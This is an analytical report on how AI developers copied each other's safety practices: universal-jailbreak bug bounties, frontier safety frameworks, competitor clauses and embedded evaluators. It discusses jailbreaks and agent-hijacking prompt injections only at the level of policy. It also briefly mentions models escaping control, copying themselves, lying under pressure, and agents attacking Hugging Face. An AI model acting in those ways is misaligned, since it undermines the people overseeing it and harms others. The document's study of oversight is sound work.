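Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of prompts. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology, and Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. This narrow test is much easier to score than Twitter's open-ended contest, but it pays nothing for finding most kinds of harm, such as a model encouraging self-harm.

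### Who paid for jailbreaks first?

Anthropic appears to have been the first frontier developer to pay for jailbreaks. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (8 August 2024) that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. But Anthropic said in its announcement that it already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. The new round tested safeguards it had not yet released.

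Anthropic ran another bug bounty round in May 2025. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants tested classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) that Anthropic was preparing for models at level 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had let safety researchers apply for early access to its models but had announced no payments.

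OpenAI opened applications for a similar contest on 25 August 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to use a single universal jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic had offered up to the same amount in May. By March 2026, Anthropic had made its programme ongoing and was offering $35,000. In July, OpenAI made its contest ongoing too and doubled its top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

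OpenAI probably borrowed the form of its contest from Anthropic. Both companies asked for universal jailbreaks, tested them on dangerous biology questions and chose participants from applicants. Anthropic had started at least a year earlier. The matching $25,000 prizes are weaker evidence, because the amount is a round number and the two companies may compete for the same small group of skilled testers.

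The timing better fits the two companies responding separately to similar circumstances. OpenAI had just treated one of its GPT-5 models as High capability in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had been preparing its level 3 safeguards a few months earlier. Each company had new safeguards to test and would have had reason to invite outsiders to attack them even if the other had not.

OpenAI's public safety bounty came later still, in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would pay for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI had therefore kept its 2023 view of what makes a good bug report, but decided that some safety problems met the standard. Like OpenAI, Google excluded jailbreaks, but it had paid for certain prompt injections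 since October 2023, so the distinction already existed, whether or not OpenAI took it from Google.

The other companies have done less to include jailbreaks in their bounties. Google still excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues when it gave AI products their own programme in 2025. xAI asks people to email its safety team about jailbreaks rather than submit them to its bounty. Meta invites reports on its language models only if they show a privacy or security problem (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). Two of six developers paying for jailbreaks is not enough to show a norm, particularly since the others openly exclude them.

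### Secrecy and legal risk

Both programmes that pay for universal jailbreaks require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, and they may not share the test questions or details of the safeguards. These rules are meant to keep jailbreaks from people who could use them to obtain dangerous information about biology, but they also prevent participants from telling the public what they found. Brundage and colleagues had wanted bounties partly so that outsiders could check developers' safety claims, and warned that private submissions would provide little assurance without clear rules for handling them. OpenAI's security bounty is more open, as it aims to let researchers publish within 90 days.

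*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, argued that developers' terms of service discourage good-faith research by people outside these programmes. A developer can close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and may be able to sue. Many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but the paper found that existing ones protected only security research. A researcher testing a model for bias could therefore have less protection than one testing the company's servers for security flaws.

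The promises also vary in strength. OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though its security bounty doesn't pay for it. Meta's *Terms & conditions* protect a researcher only if Meta decides, in its "sole discretion", that she has complied with all its rules. xAI caps the damages a participant can recover from it at $200.

### Proposals for shared reporting

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a system for reporting all kinds of AI flaws, with an independent panel to adjudicate. The panel would address a weakness of current bounties, in which the company that receives a report also decides whether it is valid and what it is worth. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed broader reforms, which Piao and colleagues summarise as standard reports, legal protection, and a way to relay reports to other companies in the supply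 chain. Relaying matters because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then reviewed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels. The team built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets someone write one report and send it to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. It accepts any kind of flaw, including those that most bounties exclude.

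The companies' response has been cooperative but limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and staff from Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA were among the 49 experts who gave feedback. Helping to design a reporting form does not commit a developer to paying for reports, passing them on or fixing the flaws they describe. Anthropic's bounty terms could even work against the tool's main purpose, because a participant who found a jailbreak that also worked on a rival's model would need Anthropic's permission before warning the rival.

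## Who followed the first frontier safety framework, and what did they copy?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own. Software companies had run bug bounties for years before AI developers opened theirs, but frontier safety frameworks had no such history before the RSP. The documents are public, so anyone can check which parts of the RSP the later ones kept.

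### How the first framework worked

By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It worried about people using a dangerous model, but also about the company merely having one, because someone could steal it or it could escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore wanted some safeguards in place before it trained such a model, not just before it released one. The policy had four steps:

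1. Set a capability threshold. One way for a model to reach level 3, for example, was to succeed at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself.
2. Test the model as it grows. Anthropic would run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improved methods.
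3. Prepare the safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic needed security that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to breach and that states could breach only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it needed experts to try for dozens of hours per topic to get catastrophic help from the model, and fail.
4. Pause if the safeguards aren't ready. If a test raised the alarm before the security was in place, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

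Anthropic designed the tests to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering one test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next. It would then be at about two thirds of the dangerous level (4 ÷ 6), and its effective compute could grow by another half during testing before reaching that level. This margin helps only if dangerous abilities grow fairly steadily with effective compute and the tests detect them. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

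The RSP also included other practices that were already spreading. Level 2 required a model card and a way for users to report harmful outputs. Level 3 allowed Anthropic to give a dangerous model to a small group of vetted users, much as it did with Mythos in 2026. A company that copied the whole framework would also have adopted versions of the system card and staged release.

### METR and the idea behind the framework

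In a statement for the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies. A week after Anthropic published the RSP, the centre's testing group (now METR) set out its own version in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content. It thought a good policy should cover five things:

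- limits: which signs of danger would make it unsafe to continue
- protections: which safeguards the company needs before then
- evaluation: how the company will catch the signs early
- response: whether it is prepared to pause
- accountability: how others can check that it keeps its commitments

METR, a norm entrepreneur in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, wanted to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups disagreed about when dangerous capabilities would appear, but both could accept a promise to stop if tests found them. This broad appeal also led some readers to worry that METR would seem to be offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause, so METR edited the page that October to say that it wasn't.

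METR also made frameworks easier to write. It provided sample language in 2023, and its *Published company policies* now offers example drafts and help to any frontier developer that wants to write a framework. In Granovetter's terms, this probably lowered companies' thresholds, because a company with a template needs to see fewer rivals adopt a framework before it does the same.

The name "responsible scaling policy" did not spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists at least six other names for these documents, including "preparedness framework" and "frontier AI framework". Companies may not have wanted a label associated with a competitor.

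Some of METR's other vocabulary did spread. METR used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made this one of the four threats in its framework, and OpenAI lists it in the 2025 version of its own framework among the capabilities that need more research. Anthropic called the threshold in its 2023 policy "autonomous replication", so Magic and OpenAI more likely got the longer term from METR, directly or indirectly, than from Anthropic.

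Governments were also interested early on. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its Responsible Scaling Policy in the spirit of METR's work and of proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. METR noted that the British technology secretary and a California state senator had discussed responsible scaling. By September 2023, a company could have encountered the idea without reading Anthropic's policy.

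### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

The table lists the companies in METR's order. A date after "by" is the date of the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to mention the framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the dates of the 2025 revisions.

| Company | Framework | First published | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, in 2026 |
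| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0, 22 September 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By August 2024 | |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | 1.1, 14 July 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | |
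| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft) | Final, 20 August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | |

In September 2023, METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December. Adoption was then slow for over a year. The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted three frameworks and mentioned Magic's in a footnote. *The current state of RSPs*, an overview written more than a year after Anthropic's policy, still named only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, after the 10 February deadline for companies that had promised one at Seoul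 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025), and still counted twelve that December.

This curve fits Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third rule poorly if we count all twenty companies that made the promise. The total passed a third, or about seven, during the rush around the deadline, then reached twelve and stayed there for at least nine months. Women's suffrage spread faster for two decades after its tipping point. The rule fits better if we count only the five best-known developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. That group passed a third when its second member adopted a framework in December 2023, and all five had one by March 2025. But almost any curve looks like a cascade with only five companies, so this is weak support for the rule.

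Eight of the twenty had not published a full framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025, METR called both documents "similar" to frameworks but did not count them, so the total depends partly on METR's judgement.

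Mistral, the most prominent European company among the eight, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). METR can count only public documents, but developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so a company could have one that outsiders haven't seen.

### Frameworks in China

The largest gap in adoption is among Chinese companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was at first the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026) reported that none of the three had published a framework.

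Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

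The nearest Chinese equivalent to the RSP came from outside these companies. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It says developers should add protections and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and that crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework recommends testing for this with measures that include LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions that Anthropic has also used.

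This is recognisably the same mechanism as in the RSP, with different labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two organisations meant the framework as an example for developers to adopt, which makes their role closer to METR's than to Anthropic's. The laboratory has also run its own tests. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues presented an updated assessment of frontier models' risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

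Chinese developers have been more willing to adopt other practices. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covered the staged release of GLM-5.3 by Zhipu, one of the three signatories without a framework. The four practices do not necessarily spread together.

### Which parts did the others keep?

METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine elements. The counts from the March and December 2025 editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are:

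| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 |

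Full capability elicitation means trying hard to bring out everything a model can do, so that a test doesn't underestimate it.

Nearly every company promised safeguards, security and some form of accountability. Most would want these anyway, since a developer that lets someone steal its weights loses its main asset. Fewer adopted the RSP's unusual parts, the thresholds that trigger new safeguards and the conditions for stopping development. A company that commits to stopping may have to give up a model it has spent heavily on. This pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's view that organisations most readily adopt what interferes least with their work.

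METR's approach probably makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. It drew up its original list of components by comparing the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then checked whether the nine newer policies had the same ones, so it would miss anything a later company added. Some of the changes between editions of METR's comparison may also come from how METR read the frameworks rather than from changes to the frameworks themselves. METR newly credited xAI with accountability measures, probably because xAI had replaced its draft with a final version. But it also newly credited Cohere with deployment safeguards and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, although its index showed no revised framework from either company.

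The same element can also mean different things in different frameworks. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but xAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is that its model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well the safeguards work, not what the model could do without them. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure.

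Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria adapted largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These standards are harsh for a young industry, and some of the scoring is subjective. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, and the frameworks were public, so companies could have copied far more than they did.

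The job of overseeing the policy was not widely copied into other frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to report to the board each quarter on how well the company was following it. In an assessment two years later, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Other companies may have someone who does this work without naming the job in their framework, but if they used Anthropic's policy as a template, they left out one of the easiest parts to copy.

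### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three earliest frameworks have the same basic structure. Each names some severe threats, sets capability levels for them, tests models against those levels and requires stronger safeguards above them. The details differ more:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023, later Capability Thresholds | Low to Critical at first, later High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
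| Threats in the first version | Misuse, especially for weapons; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; machine-learning research |
| Threats at the end of 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyber operations (under study) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
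| Example of a threshold for AI research | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

OpenAI's first version scored a model's risk after adding safeguards, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their levels by what a model could do without them. OpenAI could release a model that scored "medium" or below and keep developing one that scored "high" or below. Anthropic also counted abilities that someone could add for less than 1% of the original training cost, because a thief could strip out the safeguards that cheaply. In April 2025, OpenAI moved closer to both rivals by switching to capability thresholds that trigger safeguards.

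Anthropic may also have borrowed from other developers. In 2023 it sorted whole models into safety levels, but by March 2025 it was using separate thresholds for separate capabilities, as Google DeepMind had done since the first version of its framework. One of Anthropic's newer thresholds is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic's policy has almost the same phrase, and METR cited that policy in August 2024, two months before Anthropic first revised the RSP. Magic may have influenced Anthropic, or both may have got the wording from the same advisers, so the order in which the frameworks were published is a poor guide to who copied whom.

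All three companies worry that a model could help people with little expertise or money make a biological weapon, but they measure the added danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. The early 2025 version of Anthropic's framework compared it with the online resources available in 2023. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, even if the companies agreed on every test result.

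The two companies' lists of threats also diverged. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar threat, harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis that September. Google DeepMind is therefore unlikely to have been following OpenAI's list. The EU's code of practice, which appeared in July and includes harmful manipulation, is a more likely influence.

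The overlap in the lists is also weak evidence of copying. By the end of 2025, all three lists covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research in some form, but experts who had never read the RSP could easily have chosen the same three areas. The general structure is more distinctive, and METR had set it out in 2023.

### Cohere's framework

Cohere published its framework in February 2025. By METR's December count, it has four of the nine elements: deployment safeguards, weight security, accountability and plans for updates. It has no capability thresholds, no schedule for evaluations, no commitment to full elicitation and no conditions for halting deployment or development.

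Cohere's framework also covers different threats, namely malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or illegal discrimination. METR explains that the document focuses on risks to Cohere's business customers. A bank that uses a model to sort job applications, for example, has good reason to worry about discrimination but probably little reason to worry that the model could help design a pathogen.

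Cohere may have been right about its own risks. If each company had responded only to the dangers of its own products, we would expect frameworks to vary in this way, and a company well behind the frontier would have little to say about catastrophe. But that does not easily explain why Cohere published a "Frontier Model Framework" at all, since an ordinary security policy would have covered the same ground.

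The most likely reason Cohere published its framework is the promise it made at Seoul, since the deadline fell that same month. Publishing a document was the most visible part of that promise, but the signatories had also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Cohere's framework has no such thresholds, though they were the part of the promise that could have forced the company to change its plans.

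Cohere had examples to work from. METR's August 2024 comparison included extracts from the first three frameworks, and since 2023 METR had offered guidance on much simpler policies for developers that weren't advancing the frontier. A small company could have written a short framework with one or two thresholds, even if it didn't expect to reach them for years. Cohere evidently thought a company like itself should have a framework, but not that the framework had to include a threshold.

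## What happens when a commitment depends on what rivals do?

Cohere gave up little by publishing its framework, because it hadn't promised to delay anything. A company can lose far more by promising to hold back a model until it is safer, and how much it loses depends on its rivals. If they hold back too, it keeps its place in the market, but if they don't, it falls behind and the public still faces the risk from their models.

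Anthropic hoped this dependence would lead to what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. One company announces a demanding policy, others introduce similar ones, and the policies become a voluntary standard or the basis for a law. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible incentives: a company known for safety may attract customers and staff, gain influence over future regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation after an accident.

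### The race as an assurance game

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as a long round of testing before every release. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's, counting both profit and safety.

| | B adopts | B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A doesn't adopt | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

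Each company does best if both adopt the safeguard. A company that adopts it alone does worst, because it pays for it, loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's model. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each player wants to cooperate only if it is fairly sure the other will.

Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will adopt. On average, A gets 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p from adopting and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from not adopting. Adopting is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least two thirds. If each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will adopt, neither adopts, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both adopted.

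In this game, an early adopter can change its rivals' behavior without changing their preferences. If A promises to adopt the safeguard whatever happens, and B believes it, then p is 1 for B and B adopts too. A promise to adopt only if B does is much weaker, because unless B had doubts about A's payoffs, it already knew that A would prefer to adopt in that case.

The result also depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured for AI companies. If customers rewarded a lone adopter enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1, the required probability would fall from two thirds to one half. If a company could gain 5 rather than 3 by undercutting a rival that had adopted, it would never adopt, even if it were certain that the rival would. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and setting an example would not persuade the rival to adopt. Proponents of the race to the top are in effect assuming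 that the industry is closer to the first game, in which a company does better by adopting if its rival does too.

Assurance gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose the safeguard is worthwhile only if all five of the best-known developers adopt it, and each company judges its four rivals' decisions to be independent. A company would then need to think each rival about 90% likely to adopt, which makes the chance that all four do so roughly two thirds (0.9⁴). With twelve companies, it would need to think each rival about 96% likely to adopt.

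### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

A company that strengthens its safeguards because its rivals do may also follow them in weakening safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six companies compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, these companies may weaken their own.

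| Company | Clause first appeared | What the company may take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, for emergencies; broadened in October 2024 | Another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025; narrowed in September 2025 | At first, whether other developers adopt similar protocols; later, mainly whether similar public models have weaker security |
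| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe could happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | How much the model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic's 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before using it. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic might lower its requirements even without an emergency, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

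Five other companies had a clause within about six months of that change, but the dates are weak evidence that they copied it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included theirs in their first frameworks, which the Seoul commitments required that month. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with existing tools in general, and Amazon doesn't mention competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is much closer to Anthropic's. Both apply when another developer passes a danger level without matching safeguards, and both require the company to be open about its decision. But OpenAI added stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. METR had recommended a similar exception in its 2023 guidance, so OpenAI could have taken the idea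 from METR, Anthropic or both.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a company may achieve little by refusing to help a terrorist who can already get help from a rival's model. But Williams and colleagues point out that, to rely on this argument, the company would need to know that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that a second weakly guarded model wouldn't add much risk.

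It is hard for a company to establish how dangerous a rival's model is and how well it is guarded. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't tell for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about its rivals' models. Companies also keep some safeguards secret. Even if a company gets both judgements right, a terrorist may not know about the more dangerous model, may find it difficult to switch or may be able to do more with two models than with one. Other risks grow with each weakly guarded model. If a model might give dangerous health advice, more users mean more people harmed. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

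Williams and colleagues describe two ways that standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. Companies could also make a series of small reductions that each look harmless. For example, if six companies each relaxed a safeguard and each change raised the total risk by 5%, the total risk would end up 34% higher (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34). OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its own safeguards can fall, but that limit still depends on what the least careful company does.

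A competitor clause may nonetheless make a company more willing to adopt a safeguard. In the assurance game, a company no longer risks ending up with 0 if it can drop the safeguard when its rival doesn't adopt it. Two companies with such clauses could both adopt the safeguard and keep it, provided each can see what the other is doing. But suppose each has an independent 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has weaker safeguards. The chance of five years without a mistake is about 35% (0.9¹⁰), and one mistake could lead both to lower their safeguards.

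### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026, Anthropic went beyond a competitor clause and rebuilt its whole policy around the problem of how rivals act. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The difference between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry is greatest for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic promised to attempt ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, and publish Risk Reports. It recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using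 or stealing its model. That would probably require security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, which Anthropic had presented as its own commitment in the previous version.

Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, though it kept its existing level 3 protections. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

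An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model and no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **All relevant competitors are safe.** If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
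- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

"Highly capable" is a high bar here, roughly a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

The promise about safe competitors is a cautious assurance game strategy. A company with the payoffs in the table would need to be only two-thirds sure of its rival, whereas Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. One careless company could therefore release it from the promise. The promise to match a better safeguard is more unusual, because Anthropic has committed in advance to imitate its rivals. Its effect will depend on how much rivals reveal, since the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard works better than its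 own.

### Honest revision or broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3, argued that the old policy had made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to introduce very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a strong incentive not to make that declaration. Karnofsky thought that ambitious but achievable goals would get more safety work done than standards a company could not realistically meet.

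The evidence was also less clear than Anthropic had expected when it chose its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. A company that paused on such evidence might struggle to persuade others to pause too.

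Karnofsky also doubted that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma that better coordination could solve, because he thought some companies just behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, similarly told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

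Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

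Others saw a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that some observers no longer trust AI companies' safety commitments at all. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics have a good point about assurance. A promise to pause regardless of rivals is useful because it makes rivals more confident that they won't be alone if they pause, and Anthropic has made its future promises less believable by withdrawing this one. The promise was never unconditional, since even the 2023 version had the emergency clause. But many people thought it was binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't correct them. Anthropic therefore probably lost more credibility than the change in wording alone would suggest.

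Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would be difficult to prove, because the largest rivals already had some flexibility. OpenAI had introduced its competitor clause ten months earlier, so if it lowered a safeguard after February 2026, it could be using that clause rather than following Anthropic. The clearest case of a rival matching Anthropic that year involved strengthening commitments with a new promise.

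### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

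Companies rarely say so openly that they are matching a rival. Altman's pledge is good evidence of imitation in both timing and form, because he responded quickly to Amodei and promised the same kind of access. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would never have taken such a step alone, because the company had already let METR investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face.

The two companies also faced the same political pressure. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encouraged companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do that without giving anyone employee-like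 access, so signing the accord didn't commit Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI to Anthropic's pledge.

Anthropic has carried out its pledge with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that an open letter from a group of evaluators had opposed other significant business ties of this kind.

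OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one. Apollo Research's terms differ from those METR has at Anthropic:

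| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
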